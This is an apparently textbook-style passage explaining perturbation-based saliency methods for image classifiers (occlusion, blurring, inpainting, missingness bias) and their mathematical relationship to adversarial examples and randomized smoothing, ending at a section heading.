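# Explaining image classifiers by blurring or removing regions, and how this relates to adversarial attacks

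## Classifier scores, saliency maps and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and gives each label in a fixed list a score. It does this through millions of arithmetic operations, and nobody can simply read the reason for a score from them. One family of explanation methods instead blurs or covers part of the picture, runs the classifier again and compares the scores. If blurring a dog's face makes the "dog" score drop sharply, the face probably mattered. These methods share much of their mathematics with adversarial attacks, which alter a picture very slightly to make the classifier get it wrong, and this overlap causes much of the difficulty in the subject.

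### Scores, and what blurring does to them

The network's last layer computes an unbounded number for each class, the logit. The softmax formula then converts the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The softmax score $P_c$, the classifier's confidence in class $c$, depends on the logits of all the classes. If three classes have logits 5, 3 and 0, the first has a score of 0.88. Lowering the second logit from 3 to 1 raises the first class's score to 0.98, although its own logit is unchanged. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes images that maximise a class's logit rather than its softmax score, because a search can raise the softmax score just by lowering the other classes' logits.

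In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of photographs and recorded how the classifier's output changed. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), Fong and Vedaldi blurred regions instead, and had a computer search for the region to blur. They used GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and found that blurring a well-chosen region makes the correct class's score drop sharply.

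The effect of altering a region depends on which region is chosen. In a photograph of a truck, altering a box placed by Fong and Vedaldi's method sharply lowered the truck score. But altering a box over the rear bumper, which a rival method had highlighted, raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850. Fong and Vedaldi do not explain the increase. One simple possibility is that the bumper had been raising the score of a competing class, which would lower the truck score because softmax scores sum to 1.

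A saliency map records such findings as an image-shaped array, which can be displayed as a heat map over the photograph. Its values show how much each pixel or region matters to the score of one class. "Matters" can mean at least two things: that the score would respond if the pixel changed a little, or that the score depends on what the pixel currently shows. The earliest widely used maps for deep networks measured the first, but people read them as measuring the second.

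### Gradient saliency

Those early maps came from Simonyan and colleagues. Near a given image $x_0$, they approximated the logit by a linear function,

$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0},$$

so that each entry of $w$ gives the rate at which the logit changes with one colour value of one pixel. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, delivers all of $w$ in a single backward pass. The map then takes, at each pixel, the largest magnitude among the colour channels. On their reading, the bright pixels are those that need the least change to affect the class score the most, and one can expect such pixels to lie on the object.

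Saliency maps evidently carry some information about an object's location. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, using a network trained on image labels without boxes. They got 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner. It is harder to say how much location information the maps carry, because a colour-segmentation program spread their brightest patches over the rest of the object.

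The maps are also speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations. The network may really rely on pixels scattered across the picture, or the derivative may change so quickly that its value at one exact image means little. In support of the second, they altered a picture in tiny steps. A person could not tell the last image from the first, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel still varied widely. This makes the second explanation plausible without excluding the first, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open. The speckle may also come partly from the network rather than the method, since networks trained to withstand attacks often have sharper and sparser gradients (*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 2026).

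Saturation is a separate problem for raw gradient maps. A feature can be decisive for a score and still have a derivative close to zero, because the score has levelled off. If any one of three cues is enough to push the "zebra" score to 0.99, a small change to one of them barely changes the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists this as a standing limitation of these maps.

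The most basic objection to using the gradient as a saliency map applies even to a linear classifier, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, so the map is the same for a photograph of a truck and a photograph of a beach, and cannot show what mattered in either. Fong and Vedaldi made this argument. Simonyan and colleagues, including Vedaldi, had earlier used the same linear classifier to motivate gradient maps, on the grounds that the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel.

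Fong and Vedaldi's repair is to differentiate with respect to removal. Multiply each pixel by a mask value $m_i$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. The linear classifier becomes

$$f(m \odot x) = \sum_i w_i m_i x_i + b, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_i} = w_i x_i,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The answer now depends on the image. With two pixels, weights $(3, 1)$ and values $(0, 0.8)$, the gradient ranks the first pixel on top although it contributes nothing to the output. The mask derivative gives $(0, 0.8)$, which is exactly what each pixel contributes.

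For a deep network, the same derivative, taken at a mask of all ones, is the gradient times the input. Sarpong and Commey point out that these products account for the full output only when the model is linear, and because the derivative is local, it still suffers from saturation. It also misses some objects entirely. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, where the ball always scores zero if black is coded as 0. This happens because multiplying a pixel by zero turns it black instead of removing it. If the mask replaces pixels with another value $r_i$, the derivative becomes $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. In the two-pixel example, a white replacement, $r = (1, 1)$, gives $(-3, -0.2)$, so the first pixel goes from irrelevant to dominant even though the classifier and the image are unchanged.

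### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for a correctly classified image plus a perturbation, too small to notice, that makes the network misclassify it. They found such perturbations by optimisation. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest $\delta$, in Euclidean length, such that the classifier assigns $l$ to $x + \delta$ and every pixel of $x + \delta$ stays within the legal range. Solving that exactly is hard, so in practice they minimised

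$$c\,|\delta| + \text{loss}(x + \delta,\, l)$$

for a suitable weight $c$, where the loss is small when the network favours $l$. They succeeded on every image they tried, on all the networks they studied.

These networks withstand random noise much better than optimised perturbations. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Optimised perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the perturbed images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, though usually at a much lower rate.

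Why should so little do so much? Early speculation blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the reverse, and the linear classifier is again the place to see it. Let every pixel value change by at most $\epsilon$. The output changes by $w^\top \delta$, and the most harmful choice moves each value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction hurts, giving a total change of

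$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, \bar{w}\, n,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of values. The limit on each pixel stays put as $n$ grows, while the effect grows with $n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of one brightness step in 255 to each of them moves the output by about 590 times the average weight. If the directions are random and the weights of similar size, the changes mostly cancel and the typical effect is about 1.5 times the average weight. This is also why random noise is such a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

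Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that deep networks, built largely from linear pieces because those are easier to train, should have the same weakness. They tested this with an attack that treats the network as linear and takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss for the correct label $y$. On GoogLeNet, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can encode, was enough to change a photograph's label. On MNIST, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 is much coarser but still leaves the digits legible. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That such a crude method works is decent evidence for the linear account, but it does not prove that linearity explains every adversarial example.

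Training on such images, known as adversarial training, reduced that 89.4% to 17.9% for the same attack. More than a decade later, the problem is smaller but persists. The benchmark *VanillaBench* (2026) measured the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers built for robustness at 50 to 84% on unaltered images, and 26 to 64% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that models that handle images and text together have the same weakness, using an attack on only the image-processing component.

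### Two searches for a small change

Gradient saliency and the gradient-sign attack start from the same array of numbers. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, spell out the connection. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $J = -\log f_c$, where $f_c$ is the score of the correct class, and so

$$\nabla_x J = -\frac{1}{f_c(x)} \nabla_x f_c(x).$$

The attack keeps the sign of each entry of the gradient, and the saliency map keeps its magnitude. The match is exact for softmax scores, but a map computed from the logit, like that of Simonyan and colleagues, leaves out the influence of the other classes. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector $w$, which describes how the output responds to arbitrary changes in the image. This suits an attacker, who can add anything to the image, better than someone who can only remove what is there and therefore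 needs $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, the drop in the score when $x_i$ is replaced by $r_i$.

The kinship carries over from single gradients to full searches. An attacker who only wants the correct class to lose, whichever class wins, can minimise

$$\lambda \lVert \delta \rVert + f_c(x + \delta)$$

over perturbations $\delta$ that keep the pixels in range. The search for a region whose removal destroys the score minimises

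$$\lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + f_c\big(m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot r\big)$$

over masks $m$ with values from 0 to 1, where $r$ is the replacement, for instance a blurred copy of the picture. Each has a penalty on size plus the score to be lowered, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them.

| | Adversarial perturbation | Region removal |
|---|---|---|
| Free to vary | Every colour value, up or down | One mask value per pixel, from the original towards a fixed replacement |
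| Measure of size | Length of the perturbation, or its largest pixel change | Amount of the image removed |
| Wanted result | A person notices nothing | A person can see what has gone |

Setting $\delta = (1 - m) \odot (r - x)$ expresses any masked image as a perturbed one, so region removal is a special case of perturbation that excludes most possible changes. Blurring a face affects a small area of the image but is a very large change by the attacker's measure. Liu and colleagues regard the last row of the table as the main difference between the fields, since an explanation has to be understandable and an attack has to be imperceptible. That holds for the attacks above, but less well for the printed patches their survey also covers, which replace a visible part of the scene with an adversarial pattern.

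A 224 by 224 mask still has 50,176 adjustable values, enough for a search to find a pattern that works as an attack while removing very little of the object.

### Five things called smoothing

The word "smoothing" has different meanings in research on explaining classifiers and research on adversarial attacks, so papers with similar titles can be largely unrelated.

Smoothing an image region means blurring it to remove detail that the classifier might be using. Smoothing a mask constrains the region's shape by requiring neighbouring mask values to be similar, so that the search returns a blob rather than scattered dots. Using a smooth mask doesn't require blurring the photograph, because the masked region could be replaced with flat grey instead.

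*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) produces smooth adversarial perturbations. It penalises the difference between a perturbation $\delta$ and a blurred copy of itself, $\lVert \delta - \delta * h \rVert_2^2$, where $*h$ stands for the blurring. The perturbation then varies gently from pixel to pixel, and the picture keeps its sharp edges. *SmoothFool* cites Fong and Vedaldi's finding that blurring important regions lowers confidence, but it smooths the perturbation instead of the image because smoothing the image can destroy its structure.

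SmoothGrad smooths an explanation. Smilkov and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to the picture, compute the gradient map, repeat this with fresh noise and average the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The maps look cleaner, but the only evidence that they are better in any other way was visual inspection, and a clean map isn't necessarily accurate. Sarpong and Commey show that the average is the exact gradient of the classifier's output averaged over the noise, rather than of the original output. This does not hold for versions that take absolute values before averaging.

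Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, uses the same kind of noise for defence. It builds a new classifier that returns whichever label the original one gives most often to noisy copies of the picture. Suppose the original gives the winning label with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no perturbation of Euclidean length below

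$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the new classifier's answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The probabilities have to come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability instead of certainty. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, enough to change one pixel value by 127 steps out of 255. The same classifier got 67% right with no attacker present.

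## Choosing what replaces a removed region

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing part of a photograph means putting something else in its place. A convolutional network, the type most of this research studies, slides small filters across the whole picture and cannot skip a hole. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compared 26 explanation methods and found that three choices distinguish them, the first being how a method removes features. In the two-pixel example above, changing the replacement from black to white was enough to reverse the ranking of the pixels.

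### Flat colour, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi considered three replacements. Write $x(u)$ for the original colour at pixel $u$ and $m(u)$ for the mask value there, with 1 again meaning keep. The first two mix the original with something else:

$$\text{flat colour:}\quad m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\mu$$

$$\text{noise:}\quad m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\eta(u)$$

Here $\mu$ is an average colour and $\eta(u)$ is a separate Gaussian random value for each pixel. The third averages the pixels around $u$, using Gaussian weights $g$ whose width depends on the mask:

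$$\text{blur:}\quad \sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(v - u)\,x(v), \qquad \sigma(u) = \sigma_0\,(1 - m(u))$$

The maximum standard deviation, $\sigma_0$, is 10 pixels. Fong and Vedaldi write the width as $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which would blur most where the mask is 1 and so contradicts their other two formulas. The version here uses the convention of those two formulas throughout.

Many later papers mix the original with a fully blurred copy instead. The two methods give the same result where the mask is 0 or 1 but differ in between. At 0.5, the mixture keeps half the contrast of the finest detail, while a 5-pixel blur keeps almost none of it.

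Flat colour and noise remove everything inside the region, but they add sharp contrasts that a search can exploit. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a search using flat colour should have deleted a pole but put sharp marks in the sky instead, producing an adversarial mask. A variant draws each new pixel at random from the image's own range of intensities. *IBO* (2024), a study of microscope images of tissue, rates this as more realistic than black or blur, though it still produces artefacts.

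Blur adds few sharp edges, but it removes only fine detail. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern with wavelength $\lambda$ by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2)$. With $\sigma = 10$, stripes 20 pixels apart lose more than 99% of their contrast, while stripes 100 pixels apart lose only 18%. The texture of a dog's fur therefore disappears, but the broad bands of sand, water and sky in a beach photograph survive. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) names seashores and mountains as cases where blur fails for this reason.

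The problem may extend beyond landscapes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly make out their labels. They also set $\sigma$ to 10, but their filter was only 21 pixels wide. This cuts off the tails of the Gaussian and reduces the effective standard deviation to about 5.6, which makes the blur milder.

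### Introduced evidence and missingness bias

Dabkowski and Gal pointed out that every replacement can add evidence of its own. If a region is painted green, the classifier may treat it as grass, which raises the scores of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". The change in score then combines the effect of removing the original content with the effect of adding the replacement.

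Their partial remedy is to make the replacement unpredictable. While training a second network to draw masks, they filled each removed region with either a blurred copy of the picture or a random colour with Gaussian noise added, choosing between the two with equal probability. They report that the masks improved greatly, because the second network could no longer rely on any one kind of replacement.

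Jain and colleagues showed that what replaces a removed region can systematically bias a classifier's predictions. They blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and gave the images to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. When half of each image was missing, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares resembles. In their example of a flatworm, the network gave a wrong label whether they removed the most important, least important or randomly chosen patches. They call this distortion missingness bias. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same result. Blurring them reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

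The bias also affects explanations. LIME hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight replacement colours and compared the highest-ranked regions. For the ResNet-50, the regions selected with two different colours overlapped little more than two random selections would. At least one of the maps in such a pair must be a poor guide to the classifier, and LIME provides no way to tell which.

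In medicine, the distortion can favour a particular diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a classifier of brain scans. Black patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained in full view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after random removals:

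$$\text{bias} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{class frequencies after} \,\|\, \text{class frequencies before}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they differ more. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem on tissue slides in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, where black or solid patches don't resemble anything a microscope would show.

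### How much of the drop is an artefact

If blurring a region lowers the score, part of the fall may come from artefacts of the blur rather than from lost information. A narrow blur creates almost no artefacts but removes very little information. Widening it removes more but takes the picture further from the training data, until the region is close to a flat colour. To choose a radius, Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, blurred whole ImageNet photographs more and more strongly and measured a ResNet-50's accuracy. They required accuracy to fall to zero, and chose $\sigma = 14$.

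They then put an upper limit on the artefacts at that radius. Given a saliency map, they blurred a growing share of the pixels, starting with the most important ones, and measured the area above the accuracy curve, $F$. Starting with the least important ones gave a second area, $U$. Each area has a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts:

$$F = F_I + F_A, \qquad U = U_I + U_A$$

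An experiment measures only the totals. But the information part cannot be negative, so $U_A$ is at most $U$.

This limits the artefacts from blurring unimportant pixels, while the quantity of interest is $F_A$. The two could differ, for instance because important pixels cluster and unimportant ones scatter. So Brocki and Chung repeated the experiment with saliency maps from other photographs, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. Such a map has nothing to do with the picture, so both orders should destroy equal amounts of information. Any difference between the new areas, $F^s - U^s$, must then come from artefacts, which gives

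$$F_A \le U + \max(F^s - U^s,\, 0).$$

They took both $U$ terms from the saliency method with the smallest $U$, to keep the limit tight.

With up to 40% of the pixels blurred, artefacts could account for at most 13% of the measured area for plain gradient maps, 6% for SmoothGrad and 37% for a random ranking. Most of the damage from blurring pixels in the order given by a reasonable map therefore seems to be real loss of information. This conclusion depends on the artefacts not being tailored to the individual image, so it does not cover masks optimised by a search. Brocki and Chung give these limits for a single blur radius, so the claim that artefacts grow with the blur is inferred rather than measured.

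### Filling the region from its surroundings

Another approach is to put back something that could plausibly have been there. In prediction difference analysis, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, treat the region as unknown and average over its possible contents:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \sum_{x_r} p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)$$

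Here $x_r$ is the content of region $r$, and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the image. In practice, this means drawing several fillings that fit the surroundings, running the classifier on each and averaging the scores. They report the difference as a weight of evidence:

$$\text{WE}_r = \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

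If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, and the region carried about 3.2 bits of evidence for the class. A negative value means the region counted against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face supported the label and parts of the body counted against it, probably because the white body supported the runner-up, "white wolf".

Covert and colleagues argue that this average is the only form of removal consistent with the axioms of probability. If the score is the probability of a class given all the pixels, then those axioms determine the probability given only some of them, and the formula above gives it. This is a good reason to prefer the method in principle, but the argument depends on reading a softmax score as a probability, and the method requires the true distribution of images, which is unknown.

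Zintgraf and colleagues approximated that distribution locally. They slid a 10 by 10 pixel window across the image, used a multivariate normal distribution to model the window's content from the surrounding 14 by 14 patch, and drew ten samples at each position. One image took about 20 minutes with the small network AlexNet and 70 minutes with the larger VGG. Noisy linear imputation, from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), takes much less computation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its neighbours, solves the resulting equations for all the missing pixels together, and adds noise.

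These methods also change what a saliency map means. In prediction difference analysis, a pixel scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues compared filling the removed region with their samples and filling it with patches copied from other photographs. Their samples produced maps that concentrated more on the object and gave less weight to predictable pixels, for instance in a picture of a saxophone. They regard this as an improvement, and it is one if the aim is to find information that the rest of the picture lacks. But a classifier can depend heavily on pixels that are easy to guess, and these maps can understate that dependence.

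Filling a large region takes a stronger model. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a generative network trained to complete pictures. Their method, FIDO, gives every pixel its own probability of removal. It samples masks that keep or drop each pixel outright, fills the gaps, and adjusts the probabilities to find a small region that keeps the score high. They ran it with six replacements on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

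| Replacement | Saliency metric (lower is better) | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the training data | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder, an older type of generator | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Contextual Attention GAN, the strongest generator | −0.021 | 57.0% |

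Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric uses the classifier's score on the tightest rectangular crop around the highlighted region, enlarged to full size. If the crop covers a fraction $a$ of the image and gets a score $p$, the metric is $\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$, which is lower, and so better, for small crops that the classifier still recognises. The crop contains no filled-in pixels, so the strongest generator has no built-in advantage on this metric, which makes its lead more convincing.

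That generator came last at localisation, which tests whether a box around the map matches one a person drew around the object. Chang and colleagues reply that a compact map need not cover the whole object. Their argument has some merit, since a box placed in the centre of every picture had an error of 46.9%, about as good as the best result in the table.

A good generator is also not enough by itself. Fong and Vedaldi's search uses mask values between 0 and 1, so it is unclear which pixels the generator should fill. When Chang and colleagues added their generator to that search, they had to pick a cut-off. The saliency metric on 1,000 images ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the cut-off, while FIDO reached −0.092 with the same generator.

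### Inpainters that restore the evidence

If one wheel is removed from a photograph of a car, a capable inpainting model will use the rest of the car to fill in another wheel. The classifier's score then barely changes, so the map marks the wheel as unimportant, no matter how much the classifier relies on wheels.

This complicates one of Chang and colleagues' own checks. They removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and found that the classifier gave the correct class a higher score after generative filling than after blur, noise or average colour. They took this as a sign that the filling was good, since removing scattered pixels should not destroy an object. But the scores would also stay high if the generator redrew the object. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) raises the related objection that generative filling constrains explanations too strongly. It replaces the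 generator's output with knockoffs, synthetic variables that imitate the correlations among the originals.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) show in *Inpainting Insights* that an inpainter can restore the object it was meant to remove. They masked three rose hips, but slivers of the fruit remained visible at the mask's edges. The inpainter, LaMa, rebuilt the fruit from these slivers, and the classifier stayed confident. When they widened the mask by 8 pixels to hide the slivers, LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

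One version of LIME fills removed regions with LaMa, a comparatively small network that fills a gap in a single pass, because LIME needs about 1,000 altered images per explanation. Diffusion models, which build a picture up over many steps, produce better fillings but are too slow for that. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME ranked the plaster first when it used LaMa, but not with any of eight ways of choosing a flat colour. Flat colour fails when it resembles what it covers, or when the outline of the region reveals what was there.

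On 100 ImageNet photographs, LaMa with masks widened by 3 pixels had an average saliency metric of −1.816, compared with −1.625 for LIME with flat colour. The metric is logarithmic, so this difference means the ratio of crop area to score was about 17% lower. The gain was modest compared with the variation between images, and repeated runs agreed slightly less well than with flat colour. Each explanation took about 12 seconds, compared with 4 for flat colour.

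LaMa's images also looked far more natural by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images using a classifier's internal activations. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa and 30.5 for flat colour. This is good evidence that the altered images stay close to ordinary ones, but it is not evidence that the object has gone, because an inpainter that restored every object perfectly would have an even lower distance.

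Earlier, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, combined LIME with an older inpainter, DeepFill. They found the combination more robust than ordinary LIME on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, which DeepFill could fill well. In Lindl and colleagues' comparison, DeepFill's distance was 56.5, worse than flat colour's, so inpainting does not guarantee a natural-looking image.

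Diffusion models can also introduce evidence for another class. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint important regions as the classifier's second-choice class. Stable Diffusion handles isolated pixels badly, so the method works in 16-pixel patches. It repaints at most half the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often just adds a new object of the second class.

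One way to avoid restoration is to specify what the filling should show. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites medical work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. A scan with the lesion is then compared with one without it. This works only when someone already knows which evidence to remove.

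### Removing a region inside the network

Some networks don't need a replacement. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues left out the tokens for the removed region.

Their transformer often kept its original prediction when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. They also removed the people from 21,634 photographs, and the transformer's labels for the other objects changed less than a ResNet-50's did when the people were blacked out.

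Part of this advantage comes from the architecture, since the transformer had much less missingness bias than the ResNet-50 even with blacked-out patches. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Black patches can still bias transformers, including the brain-scan classifier that leaned towards "healthy".

Dropping tokens cannot partly remove a patch, so a search that follows gradients through intermediate mask values cannot use this method directly. The positions of the remaining patches also still reveal the outline of the removed region.

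Convolutional networks need a more complex method. Black pixels do not stay at zero as they pass through the network, because most layers add constants or rescale their inputs. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) therefore pass the mask through the network alongside the image. After each convolution, they compute the share of each activation's inputs that came from visible regions. They set the activation to zero if that share does not exceed a threshold, then repeat this with the updated mask at later layers. When no region is removed, the modified network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

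To test the method, they looked for the smallest sets of pixels that were enough for a classifier to give the original label. In a photograph of an ibex, each of four flat replacement values produced a set that the network still classified as "ibex" but that contained no part of the animal. The set found by switching off activations overlapped with the animal. They then pasted such sets onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the classifier still gave the original label. Their method did 30 to 40% better on average, and no flat value was consistently the best of the rest. On backgrounds taken from other photographs, the classifier gave the original label only about 20% of the time under the strictest confidence requirement.

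Their method cannot cleanly separate visible pixels from removed ones at a boundary, because some filters cover both at once. Scattered masks make this leakage worse. The method also requires access to the network's internals, so it cannot be used on commercial classifiers that return only scores.

Retraining the classifier is another option. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with half the patches of each image hidden, which made it much less biased. But the retrained model is a different classifier from the one that needed explaining.

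Sridhar and colleagues correct the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier itself. They replace the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, choosing the matrix $W$ and constant $b$ so that predictions on images with patches removed match those on the intact images. On brain scans, this improved LIME's maps by their measure. But the training target remains "tumour" even when the removed patches contained the tumour, so the correction may cancel some of the real loss of evidence along with the bias.

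### Matching the replacement to the image and the classifier

| Image or classifier | Replacement | Reason and caution |
|---|---|---|
| Objects with fine texture, such as animals | Blur of 10 to 14 pixels | Adds few sharp edges; check that the classifier no longer recognises the fully blurred photograph |
| Sea, sky, mountains | Inpainting, or random colour with noise | Blur leaves large shapes recognisable |
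| Digits on a plain background | The background colour | It looks natural here, but erasing part of an 8 can leave a 3 |
| Small objects on a predictable background | Inpainting with a slightly widened mask | Leftover edges let the inpainter rebuild the object |
| Parts that their surroundings predict, such as a wheel | Blur, or several flat colours | An inpainter may paint the part back |
| Medical scans and tissue slides | Inpainted healthy tissue | Black patches can shift the diagnosis; the inpainter has to suit this kind of image |
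| Vision transformers | Dropped tokens | Needs no colour, but removes whole patches only |
| Convolutional networks with accessible internals | Switched-off activations | Some information leaks at the region's border |
| Classifiers that return only scores | Several replacements, with the maps compared | If the maps disagree, the replacement is driving part of the result |

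## Covering the image patch by patch or with random masks

Once a replacement is chosen, the next step is to decide which regions to remove. The simplest methods cover regions in a fixed pattern, by trial and error, or at random, and measure how the classifier's score changes. They use only the classifier's outputs, so they work on any classifier that returns scores.

### Sliding a patch over the picture

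In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier that labels a photograph correctly has found the object or is going by its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the output at each position. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image $x$ and note the score $f_c(x)$.
2. Cover a square at position $p$ and run the classifier again.
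3. Store the drop in the score.
4. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole picture.

The drop at position $p$ is

$$\Delta(p) = f_c(x) - f_c\big(m_p \odot x + (1 - m_p) \odot r\big),$$

where the mask $m_p$ is 0 inside the square and 1 elsewhere, and $r$ is the replacement, here flat grey. For an image $W$ pixels wide, a patch $k$ pixels wide and a stride of $s$, this takes

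$$\left(\frac{W - k}{s} + 1\right)^2$$

runs of the classifier, plus one for the intact image. A 32-pixel patch moved 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image has 25 × 25 = 625 positions. Covering single pixels instead would take 50,176 runs. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, put the cost of going pixel by pixel at up to several hours per image.

Each pixel's value can be the average of the drops from all the patches that cover it. With these settings, 16 patches cover most pixels but only one covers a pixel in the corner, so the map is based on much less evidence at the edges than in the middle.

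In one of Zeiler and Fergus's three photographs, of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the "pomeranian" score and made "tennis ball" the top label. In another, the strongest feature in the network's last convolutional layer responded to lettering on a car, but the score depended most on the wheel. A strong internal response is therefore a poor guide to what the score depends on. The classifier used the object in all three photographs, but three chosen examples aren't enough to tell how often it does so.

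Because the dog's softmax score also falls when the ball gains evidence, Stefani and colleagues define the drop on the logit instead.

### Redundant evidence

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of two dogs a "dog" score of 0.95. Covering either dog lowers the score to 0.93, covering both lowers it to 0.05, and covering anything else has no effect. The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. A patch that covers only one dog at a time never lowers the score by more than 0.02, so the map is almost blank even though nearly the whole score depends on the dogs.

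Covert and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of removing one feature at a time, because a group of correlated features can matter a great deal together while each gets a value near zero. A larger patch helps only if the dogs stand close enough for one patch to hide both. Covering regions in pairs would find them, but a 7 by 7 grid of squares has 1,176 pairs, 18,424 triples, and about 560 trillion subsets in all. Every method below tries only some of those subsets.

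### Removing segments until the label changes

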